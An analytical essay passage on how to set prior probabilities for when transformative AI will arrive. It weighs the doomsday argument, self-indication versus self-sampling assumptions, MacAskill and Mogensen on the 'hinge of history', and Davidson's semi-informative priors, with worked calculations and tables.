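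The argument always shifts probability towards a smaller total, but it doesn't always make an early end likely. Someone who initially gave an early end a one-in-a-million chance would raise that to about one in a thousand.

Olum argues that the calculation omits a piece of evidence, which is that the person doing it exists at all. On the self-indication assumption (SIA), a theory gains credence in proportion to the number of observers it implies. The theory with 200 trillion people gets a thousandfold boost because it offers a thousand times as many chances to exist, and then a thousandfold cut because a place as early as the 60 billionth is a thousand times less likely. In general, for a theory with *N* observers,

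prior × *N* × (1/*N*) = prior,

and the 5% stays at 5%. The same factor bears on Gott's rule, as long-lasting things are more likely than short-lived ones to be around when someone looks, and with that correction Olum gets the same result as Caves.

Olum supports SIA with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On SSA alone, you should be 99% sure of heads, since on tails you would probably be in a higher room. Olum thinks the answer is 50%. He compares two experiments that draw their subjects from a large pool. If the experimenter picks everyone at random, being picked is strong evidence of tails, and learning that your room number is low brings the odds back to even. The answer is 99% only if the experimenter guarantees you a place however the coin lands,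 and she can't guarantee everyone in the pool a place. Believers in the doomsday argument, he says, have to assume that their own existence was guaranteed in this way.

He adds that the doomsday argument would give people absurd powers. If astronomers thought that a nearby star had probably exploded, humanity could commit to colonising space if and only if it had. An explosion would then lead to a vast future population, which would make people alive today improbably early, so the doomsday argument would imply that the star probably did not explode.

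SIA has its own problem, which Bostrom calls the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They plan an experiment to decide between the theories, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because, under SIA, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable. Olum is willing to side with the philosopher, though he suggests that theories of very large universes might deserve lower priors. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) responds that the doomsday argument also produces near-certainty about distant places that nobody has observed, but in the opposite direction.

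The dispute is still open. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, reply that Olum's defence of SIA fails, but that one can consistently reject both SIA and the doomsday argument. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, claims to have a version of the argument that holds even under SIA. He argues that a preference for more observers in total doesn't determine how many of them are in our own species, because the extra ones could live elsewhere in the universe. He estimates the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year, or 15% over 80 years. In Bostrom's example, the chance of an early end is 5% or 98% depending only on which assumption one chooses, so the argument is a poor basis for any forecast.

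### An end to the reference class

Even if the 8% were sound, it would be the chance that human births stop, and TAI would not necessarily stop them. The agricultural and industrial revolutions were both followed by many more births than had come before. If people keep having children after TAI, it could be certain to arrive next year without changing the 8%. An asteroid or a pandemic could also end human births without AI.

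Bostrom notes that the end could also come without extinction, if humans turn themselves into "posthumans" who belong to a different reference class. The argument would then show only that this change will probably come before vastly more humans have lived. The argument also allows for a very long future if the birth rate falls. At 13 million births a year instead of 130 million, the chance of an end within 80 years drops from 8% to under 1%.

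Machines make the choice of class harder, because whether SSA counts for or against TAI depends partly on whether the class includes them. Leslie thought the question hardly mattered for the next few centuries, because he saw little chance in that time of moving human thought into machines that people would call human. Bostrom answered that many who had studied the question expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. If the class includes such machines, and TAI leads to trillions of them, then people alive today would be extraordinarily early members. SSA would then count against TAI, or at least against TAI that creates so many minds. If the class excludes machines and they replace humans, SSA counts in favour of TAI, since TAI would bring an early end to the class. If the class excludes machines and humans carry on as before, SSA has no bearing on TAI.

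### Counting the people who ask

A different reference class gives a much earlier estimate for TAI. When Open Philanthropy announced Davidson's report on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suggested that the relevant observers are the people interested in AI timing. There are far more of them now than in 1956. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, a randomly chosen one probably lives near the end of the wait.

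Suppose the number doubles every *d* years. With steady doubling, the last *d* years before TAI contain as much time spent on the question as all the earlier years together. So half of all the asking takes place within one doubling of the end, three quarters within two doublings, and in general

P(TAI within *t* years) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*).

Gott's rule can also be applied to years of human attention instead of calendar years. If the total number of these years doubles every ten years, the chance of TAI within ten years is 50%, and if it doubles every five years, the chance is 75%. The hazard, meaning the yearly chance of TAI if it has not already arrived, is then constant, at about 7% for a ten-year doubling, whereas it falls over time when the rule uses calendar years.

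People who had reasoned this way since 1956, assuming that attention to the question doubled every ten years, would have given even odds of TAI within ten years at the start of each decade, and would have been wrong seven times in a row. If the odds had been even each time, the chance of seven misses in a row would have been 1 in 128. A defender could reply that the early failures involved very few people. If TAI arrived tomorrow, half of all the attention ever given to the question would have come in the last ten years, and the short forecast would have been right for that half. Both points are correct. The rule can work for the average member of the class and still be unreliable for someone who knows which year it is. Caves found the same difference between a random dog and an old one. SIA also removes the effect, because a later arrival means more people asking.

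The table applies the rule to several ways of measuring the same wait.

| What the forecaster counts | Amount so far | Chance that the wait ends within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | about 12,000 | 0.08% |
| Years since the industrial revolution began, around 1760 | 266 | 3.6% |
| Years since the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12.5% |
| Years since deep learning took off, around 2012 | 14 | 42% |
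| Attention to AI timing, doubling every 10 years | not needed | 50% |
| Attention to AI timing, doubling every 5 years | not needed | 75% |

Every row describes a wait that is still going on, and the results differ by a factor of about 900.

Bostrom shows that people can't choose the reference class to suit their question and adjust their priors to match, as Leslie believed they could. One example is the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA, assuming that this class dies out exactly when humanity does. Because the two end together, a person has the same prior for either ending before 2100, say 25%. Yet the doomsday argument gives a more alarming answer if the person counts only those who know about Crick and Watson than if they count all humans. People who think about AI timing are a similar class, since they also share recent knowledge. Bostrom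 thinks a class that includes rocks is too wide and one that leaves out everyone born before oneself is too narrow, but that many choices remain in between and picking one is partly subjective.

### When the age is not the only clue

Gott would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. Applying the rule to AI in 2026 may have a similar problem. Most people who now ask when TAI will come are asking because AI systems have recently become much more capable, so they are not asking at a random moment.

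Gott also accepts that better information gives a narrower range. When his paper came out, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the two-term limit and the odds of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it again to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left after 2,795 more days. All three ranges were right, but the first was a poor basis for planning because it extended years past the constitution's two-term limit.

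Sometimes extra information completely changes the answer Gott's rule gives. Bostrom imagines a terrorist who knows that the explosives meant for Stonehenge are already in the truck. The monument's great age gives this person no reason to expect it to last the year. Olum similarly argues that how long people survived before they could destroy themselves is almost no guide to the danger of extinction now that they can.

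The same is true of AI if TAI depends on a driver. The early decades of waiting are then poor evidence about the next one. A forecaster who knows how fast training compute is growing, and when chip production may slow that growth, has the kind of timescales that Caves says should replace Gott's rule. Gott's hazard leaves out these timescales and makes 2026 a less likely year for TAI than 1996 was, merely because 2026 came later.

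Evidence can also easily change the 12.5% prior. It corresponds to odds of one to seven, so evidence seven times as likely if TAI arrives within ten years as if it doesn't would raise the chance to 50%.

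## MacAskill and Mogensen on living at the most influential time

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed giving the claim that people alive today live at the "hinge of history" a prior so low that ordinary evidence would hardly move it. The phrase comes from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. MacAskill first questioned the hinge claim in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019). A year later, in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued at length that the claim is probably false.

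MacAskill describes two views that would make ours the most influential time. On the "time of perils" view, which he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity can already destroy itself but is not yet wise enough to be safe, and the danger will later fall. On the "value lock-in" view, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first AI far beyond human level will fix the values that govern the rest of history, either its own or those of the people who control it.

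### What counts as influence

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. Spending directly excludes investing, which for him includes recruiting more altruists. He wants to help people who care about the distant future decide whether to give money away now or invest it for their successors. At a 5% return after inflation, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold, so only unusually good opportunities would justify spending it today.

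Influence in this sense also requires knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have redirected all of human history but had no way of knowing it lived at a pivotal time yet had little influence.

The claim he tests is that we are among the very most influential people ever, say the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. For the prior he uses the self-sampling assumption, under which a person's chance of being among the top *m* of *n* people is *m*/*n*. If people settled 0.1% of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, each with as many inhabitants as the Earth might have over the next billion years, there would be a trillion trillion people to come. The chance of being among the million most influential would then be

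10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18,

or one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be one in a hundred million. To get from there to 10%, someone would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill points out that a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a factor of around 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology are worth much more than the trial.

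He also calls the claim "fishy". Any order of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically unlikely, but a random-looking order gives nobody a reason to doubt the shuffle, while a pack in perfect order does. In the same way, someone who concludes that they live at the hinge of history should suspect their own reasoning. One of his examples is the Qin philosopher Li Si, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". (Qin did go on to unify China, so Li Si had a point.)

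In the forum post, MacAskill estimates how often such evidence misleads people. If people in just one century of the past 10,000 years had equally good reasons to think they were at the hinge, the false alarm rate is about 1%, and the evidence can multiply the odds by at most about 100. He considers one century a generous assumption, given the Reformation, the world wars and the founding of several religions.

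MacAskill thinks the present is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single person can reach almost everyone, and its economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. At even 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would reach 10^19 times today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. He regards rapid growth as the best argument that we live at the hinge of history, but thinks it doesn't settle whether the hinge is now or a few centuries away. In the forum post, he put the final probability that the hinge is this century at 0.1% to 1%, and called the range "very made-up and very unstable". The later paper gives no figure, and *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* calls the omission regrettable.

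### Mogensen on short futures

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill's claim differs from Parfit's. Parfit meant a time when preventing extinction is especially urgent because the future is in doubt. MacAskill's claim includes a vast future for humanity, so anyone who knew it to be true would know that humanity was not about to die out, and would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction.

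Mogensen repairs the argument by claiming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. Someone who fears extinction this century can accept that, since a modest chance of a galactic future is enough to make the expected number enormous. But it is a mistake to put the expected number into MacAskill's fraction and conclude that the prior is just as tiny.

Let *N* be the number of people still to come, counting those alive now, in millions. If *N* is known to be *n*, the chance of being among the million most influential of them is 1/*n*. If *N* is unknown, the prior is the average of those chances, weighted by how likely each value is:

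P = Σ (1/*n*) × P(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*).

The expected value of 1/*N*, written E(1/*N*), is never smaller than 1/E(*N*). It can be vastly larger because long futures dominate the average of *N* but add little to the average of 1/*N*, which depends mostly on short futures.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. In that case *N* is 7,700, so this possibility alone adds 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. The prior is therefore at least thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion, however many people there are in the other 90% of cases.

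MacAskill had made this mistake in 2019. He assumed a 0.01% chance that civilisation would last a trillion years, took the expected number of centuries to be at least a million, and concluded that this century had a one in a million chance of being the most influential. If, for illustration, civilisation lasted only 1,000 centuries in the other 99.99% of cases, the expected number would still be about a million, but the right prior would be about 1 in 1,000. In March 2020 he added a correction to the post. He wrote that the 1/*n* prior holds only on the condition that civilisation lasts *n* centuries, and that he wanted to discuss the joint claim that this century is the most influential and an enormous future lies ahead.

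Nearly all of Mogensen's 1 in 77,000 chance comes from the case in which nobody is born after us to compete for a place in the top million. The chance that we are in the top million and also have a trillion trillion successors is still about 10^−18. But Mogensen is right about Parfit, who thought the present mattered because both futures were possible.

Even 1 in 77,000 looks low, mainly because it comes from ranking individuals. If the question is whether the present *generation* is more influential than any later one, a 10% chance that it is the last gives a prior of at least 10%.

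### Whether influence grows with knowledge

MacAskill's other argument does not depend on a prior. He thinks an educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future should have passed their money on to us. That person believed witches summoned storms, could have done nothing about an asteroid, and accepted slavery as natural. The contrast with 1920 or 1970 is weaker, but even then people lacked, for instance, the idea of a nuclear winter. Since knowledge should keep growing, MacAskill expects later people to be more influential than we are.

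Mogensen finds this surprising, because earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. It can be true only if influence through successors counts as investment, and he can't find a clear line between investing and spending. MacAskill treats recruiting altruists as investment, yet he lists shaping the values of one's era as something a person in 1600 might have done directly. Mogensen also points out that a donor has to compare investing with spending. If the two had always done the same amount of good, an increase in that amount would give no reason to wait.

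MacAskill wrote in the 2019 post that an altruist a few decades ago would not have thought of the risks from advanced AI. The researcher Carl Shulman disputed this in the comments. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and other pioneers had already discussed these risks, so an altruist in 1960 could have known about them. MacAskill conceded that his claim was too strong and probably wrong. Shulman also thinks 1960 may have been a much better time to act, because each person achieves more by founding a field than by enlarging an established one by 1%.

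### Ord's prior for early centuries

The philosopher Toby Ord, also commenting on the post, accepted that no available evidence could overcome MacAskill's prior, but rejected the prior. He thinks that when a range has no known end, probability should fall with distance into the future instead of being spread evenly up to an arbitrary end date. Extinction and lock-in give a further reason to favour early centuries, since either would prevent a later century from being the most influential.

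If such an event has a constant but unknown chance of happening in each century, then after *n* centuries without one, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1/*n* for the next century. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance is 1 in 2,000. It is 1 in 4,000 under the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very low and very high chances. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the two figures to 5% and 2.5%.

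MacAskill objected that, by the same rule, the first person ever to live should have been 50% sure of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. In a world of three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to only 3/4 under the rule, though one of them has to be. The result also depends on whether the count starts with our species, with civilisation or with the first mammals. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known, but would use it where an early event rules out later ones. The chances need not add up to 1 in that case, because a lock-in may never happen.

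Ord also thought MacAskill's approach proved too much. It assumes that humanity will survive for a very long time, so it gives extinction or lock-in in the next century almost no chance before anyone looks at the dangers.

Under Ord's own prior, counted in centuries, humanity had only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without a pivotal event, and he admitted that this reflects poorly on the prior. The even prior has the opposite problem. Under it, one commenter noted, life would have been absurdly unlikely to reach the Moon within humanity's first million years.

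A forecaster who can't choose between Ord's 5% and the prior of one in a million trillion can take a weighted average of the two. Giving Ord's figure a weight of only one tenth still produces a prior of at least 0.5%, almost all of it from his figure. MacAskill agreed that, for someone unsure how to set the prior, his own would "get washed out" by models in which being early or few in number matters. Another commenter mixed several simple patterns and got 2% for the next ten centuries combined.

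### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Karnofsky addressed the same objection in 2021, when he defended his estimate of a 15% to 30% chance that this is the "most important century". He has written about a civilisation that lasts billions of years, or tens of millions of centuries, so a sceptic can argue that the prior probability for this century should be below 1 in 10 million.

He answers that if billions of years lie ahead, we are among the earliest people, and early centuries are more likely to be the most influential. He finds it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of doing so within the next 100. Either way, the average century in the period has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important for the launch. He admits that this is still about a hundred times too low for his conclusion,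 and he looks to evidence about AI to make up the difference.

The table shows what "decisive" evidence, with a factor of 100, would do to each starting point.

| Prior | Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, trillion trillion people to come | We are among the million most influential ever | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 10^16 |
| MacAskill's forum post, counting only the first tenth of civilisation's history | This is the most influential century | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
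| Mogensen, 10% chance of no successors | We are among the million most influential still to come | 1 in 77,000 | 0.13% |
| Karnofsky | This century matters most for a galactic civilisation | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Ord, counting lives | A pivotal event comes in the next century | 2.5% to 5% | 72% to 84% |

The claims differ from row to row, which accounts for some of the spread. The rest comes from the choice of prior, and the evidence on AI has no bearing on that choice.

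Karnofsky also considers other forms of the burden of proof. One is that the world doesn't change as fast as TAI would require, since the economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries. He thinks this counts against very early dates, 2036 and before. But over a longer period growth has mostly sped up, and one projection based on that record shows growth exploding between 2043 and 2065. He uses the projection only to argue that forecasts of TAI are worth considering.

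He also distrusts any way of thinking that would reliably lead people who do live in the most important century to deny it. This is a fair objection to someone who refuses to look at the evidence. It is a weaker objection to starting with a low prior, because even a lottery winner is right to expect to have lost until she checks her ticket.

### Why the tiny prior does not apply to TAI

The claim that we live at the most influential time ever ranks our time against all others, so its prior probability falls as the number of future people grows. The claim that TAI will arrive in our lifetime is only about a date, so MacAskill's kind of prior for TAI by 2100 is the same whether ten billion or a trillion trillion people live after 2100. Similarly, Britons in 1800 were living through an industrial revolution, and the billions of people born since have not made that any less likely.

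Either claim can be true without the other. Even if TAI arrives in 2035, 1960 could have been the more influential time, for the reasons Shulman gives. TAI could also arrive when nobody knows how to steer it, and that time would have little influence by MacAskill's definition. A century without TAI might be the hinge if people in it narrowly prevent a nuclear war that would have ended humanity.

Karnofsky estimates each step separately. He gives TAI about a two-thirds chance by 2100. If it comes, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in the world. If that happens, he gives at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying these numbers gives about 33% after two steps and 17% after three, close to his overall estimate of 15% to 30%. Someone who finds the result too high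 can lower any of the three numbers, and a prior about the most important century gives no reason to lower the chance of TAI by 2100 rather than one of the other two.

A link remains if TAI would settle the long-run future. The chance that we live at the hinge is then at least roughly

P(TAI in our lifetime) × P(it settles the future and we can affect how, given TAI).

MacAskill wrote in 2020 that anyone who can't believe we are among the most influential people ever must reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence. But they could reject the claim that superintelligence would lock in the future without changing their forecast of when it will arrive. Suppose TAI has a two-thirds chance of arriving this century, as Karnofsky estimates, and the chance that we live at the most influential time is at most 1%, MacAskill's upper figure. Then the chance that TAI would make this the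 most influential time, if it arrived this century, is at most 1.5%. They would have to cap the chance of TAI this century at 1% only if they were certain that TAI would settle everything and that people now could affect how.

Such a person also has good reason to doubt the even prior. A civilisation spread over a hundred million stars probably needs technology at least as advanced as TAI, so nearly all of the trillion trillion people would live after the event that settled their future. We are among the comparatively few who live before it. In the forum discussion, one of Ord's critics replied that being so early would be a strange coincidence, better explained by a short future or by early people having little influence. That objection is close to the doomsday argument, which MacAskill rejects because he accepts the self-indication assumption.

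### MacAskill's change of mind

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had come to trust the "inside view", reasoning from how a particular process works, more than the "outside view", reasoning from the assumption that broad trends will continue and that one's own time is ordinary. He had informally compared the two since 2017 and thought the inside view had given better predictions about the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI.

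This is a weak test, because he picked the cases himself and kept no formal score, which he regrets. He also says that superforecasters do not share many of his present views. His argument from investment is better. Spending on AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he expects unusually large progress towards AGI in the next five to ten years. This argument is about a cause of AI progress and doesn't depend on how many people will ever live.

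In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a century's worth of technological progress happening in a decade and list the lock-in of values among the challenges it would bring. MacAskill still asks when people can do the most good. Forethought, the research group where he works, lists a January 2026 essay he wrote with Mia Taylor titled "Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage".

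## Davidson's prior from years, researchers and computing power

A forecaster can also build causes of AI progress, such as rising investment, into the prior, as Davidson did in his 2021 report. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual figures on the time, research and computing power that went into AI, along with the fact that nobody has yet built AGI. This person knows nothing about how AI systems work or what they can do. Davidson asks what they should believe about when AGI will arrive.

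Davidson estimates an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. He chose that year so that readers could compare his figure with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of a more than 10% chance of TAI within twenty years.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the daily chance is fixed but unknown, and that before the first day every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This equals the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

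For AGI the record consists of failures. Davidson counts 64 years of them up to 2020, so the chance that the next year also passes without AGI is 65/66. The chance that sixteen years pass without it is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The rule's starting probability is too high. At Dartmouth in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, though ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The 20% is also too high, because it starts from the same 50% and is lowered only by the record of failure.

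The rule's result also depends on how much time the forecaster counts as one attempt. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 91% if an attempt lasts a year, 83% if it lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts a month.

Gott's rule likewise puts the chance of an early end too high, as it did for newly opened Broadway shows.

### Four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

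- The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first attempt succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, named after Laplace's imaginary observations, controls how quickly the chance falls as failures accumulate. The fewer there are, the faster it falls.
- The start date is the point from which failures count as evidence.
- The trial definition says what one attempt is, such as a calendar year or a 1% rise in computing power.

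If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years then pass without AGI. With one virtual success, the yearly chance falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, which Davidson thinks is far too much, since fifty failures are no great surprise at 1% a year. With ten, it barely moves, to 1/105 after fifty failures and 1/110 after a hundred, which he finds too stubborn. He prefers a value between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1. With that choice, there is an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 trials, and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is

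*m*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

His central first-trial probability is 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance that the next sixteen years also fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

Readers who rely on summaries can easily confuse the first-trial probability with the resulting probability by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is roughly the result by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have given a result of about 15%.

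### Where 1/300 comes from

Nearly everything depends on the first-trial probability. Davidson bases it on four reference classes and calls the arguments from all of them fairly weak.

Davidson gives most weight to the record of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he conservatively estimates a 1/300 chance of AGI in the first year of work, which implies a 25% chance in the first century. His optimistic estimate for the first year is 1/50, and he finds anything below 1/3,000 hard to defend.

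He also looks at technologies that transformed work and society. If there have been two of these, and their chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1/130. His third class is transformative technologies that scientific fields are trying to build. There were perhaps ten of these in 2020, and a method that predicted many of them within a decade would be wrong, which suggests limiting the yearly chance to 1/100 or even 1/300. He has the best data for famous mathematical conjectures, although they are the least similar to AGI. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year.

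From these, Davidson settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036 at the bottom and 8.9% at the top.

The start date matters less. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the result only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts it to 0.2%, but only if every year counts equally, which was deBoer's mistake. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to only 139 trials, and the result is about 3%.

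The long wait for AGI is not a good reason for a very low forecast. If the yearly chance starts at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. Within this framework, a forecast of a 1% chance of AGI by 2036 comes mostly from assuming, before anyone tried to build it, that it would probably take many centuries.

### Research instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people worked on AI in 2019 than in 1959. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI.

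He takes this from a standard economic model of research. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *L* the number of researchers and *δ* a constant. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *L* *A*^*φ*,

where *φ* measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady percentage rate, which suggests that *φ* is below 1. In that case *A* is proportional to a power of total researcher-years, so each 1% rise in research raises the technology by the same percentage. Davidson adds the assumption that every 1% rise in technology is equally likely to produce AGI.

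Davidson's use of percentages largely determines how predictable the date can be. If each researcher-year had the same chance of producing AGI, exponential growth would put most of the probability within a period of about twenty years, much like a threshold forecast. Davidson rejects that version because he doesn't think anyone knows the required effort to within a factor of ten or a hundred. His view is reasonable for someone in isolation, but it means that his prior, by design, spreads the probability over a wide range of dates.

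Davidson sets the first-trial probability for research so that a field growing at a normal rate gets the same forecast as in the calendar-year version. He takes the normal rate to be 4.3% a year, which is how fast the effective number of researchers in the United States grew between 1930 and 2014. For AI he uses 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers over the previous two decades.

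The result is easy to reproduce. At 11% growth, each year of AI research is worth about 2.5 years in a normal field, because ln 1.11/ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5. The 64 years of failure then count as 159 and the next sixteen as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is

40/(299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%,

twice the calendar-year figure. It is less than 2.5 times as high because faster growth also makes the past failures count for more. If growth has been steady, no rate however fast can push the answer past 20%, the figure from Laplace's rule.

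Estimates of the growth rate are poor. The rates in Davidson's sources range from 3% a year, for publications in the decade before 2019, to 21%, for attendance at the largest conferences. His central forecast is about 3% with the lower rate and about 11% with the higher one.

### Computing power instead of research

In the third definition, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computing power ever used to train an AI system. To convert between computing power and research, Davidson uses an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same performance 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled in that time. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of training computing power, which makes a tenfold rise in computing power equivalent to about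 eleven normal years.

He starts the count with the amount of computing a dollar could buy in 1956. By his figures, the price of computing then fell by eleven orders of magnitude up to 2020, and OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3. Together, the lower price and higher spending increased the amount of computing by nearly eighteen orders of magnitude, which counts as about 193 normal years of failure.

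Davidson expects the price of computing power to fall another hundredfold by 2036. If the largest training run then costs $100 million, it will use about 2,200 times as much compute as GPT-3, and the chance of AGI by that year is 7%. If it costs $100 billion, it will use about 2.2 million times as much, and the chance is about 12%. The average of the two chances is a little under 10%.

His central figure for computing is higher, at 15%, because he averages this method with three others based on estimates of the computing done by brains and by evolution. Two of those count failures only from the point when a training run first used more computing than a brain does in two weeks. AI passed that level shortly before GPT-3, so there have been very few failures to lower the chance.

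The estimates therefore rise from 4% to 8% to 15% for two reasons. Research and computing have grown faster than usual, so more attempts fit into the same sixteen years, and some of the computing versions also leave out most of the past.

### The weights behind 8%

Davidson combines the three definitions and assigns some probability to AGI being impossible to build. He chose the weights by intuition.

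| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on training compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

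The high case also puts 80% of its weight on late start dates, compared with 15% in the central case.

These are starting weights for 1956, and the failures since then change them. Davidson illustrates this with a button whose behavior depends on a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it lands tails, the chance is 1%. The chance of a pop on the first press is therefore 40.5%. If that press is silent, the coin probably landed tails, and the chance of a pop on the second press falls to about 14%. In the same way, a version of the model that made AGI very likely by 2020 loses weight because AGI had not arrived by then.

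This means that someone who initially thinks AGI is easier to develop can end up giving it a lower chance. Suppose someone gives a 20% weight to AGI being impossible and the rest to the calendar-year version. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the decades of failure raise the weight on impossibility to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight rises only to 29%, and the chance is 6.3%.

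### What has happened since

Davidson calculated that his central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI, mostly because fewer years would remain. These figures imply that he gave AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving by 2025. Unless today's systems count as AGI, the outcome he thought more likely happened, but almost every other forecast would also have been right about this.

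Davidson calculated the 4.6% in 2021 from the growth in computing power he expected, and actual growth has been much faster. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is about 1,667 times the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. If each 1% increase in computing power counts as one trial, this rise amounts to ln 1,667/ln 1.01 ≈ 746 trials. The table compares this with the number of trials that Davidson's assumptions imply for the whole period from GPT-3 to 2036.

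| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | Its compute (FLOP) | Trials from GPT-3 to 2036 | Share already used by Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (conservative) | 6.5 × 10^26 | 772 | 97% |
| $1 billion (used for the 8%) | 6.5 × 10^27 | 1,004 | 74% |
| $100 billion (aggressive) | 6.5 × 10^29 | 1,467 | 51% |

If compute had grown evenly, it would have reached Grok 4's level in about 2032 on the middle path and about 2028 even on the aggressive path. Models released since Grok 4 may have used more compute.

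Spending explains much of the gap. The middle path requires the cost of the largest training run to grow by about 40% a year, while 80,000 Hours puts recent growth at about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the cost would rise from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $1.1 billion by 2026, ten years earlier than on the middle path.

This has surprisingly little effect on the forecast. In the version of the model that counts five doublings of compute as equal to one doubling of research, a tenfold rise in compute after GPT-3 had a 2.2% chance of producing AGI. After Grok 4, the next tenfold rise has a 2.0% chance. If the largest training run grows another thousandfold by 2036, the chance of AGI by then is about 6%, and if it grows ten-thousandfold, about 8%. The extra compute brought more attempts, all of which failed, and the forecast now depends on how much further growth the chip supply allows.

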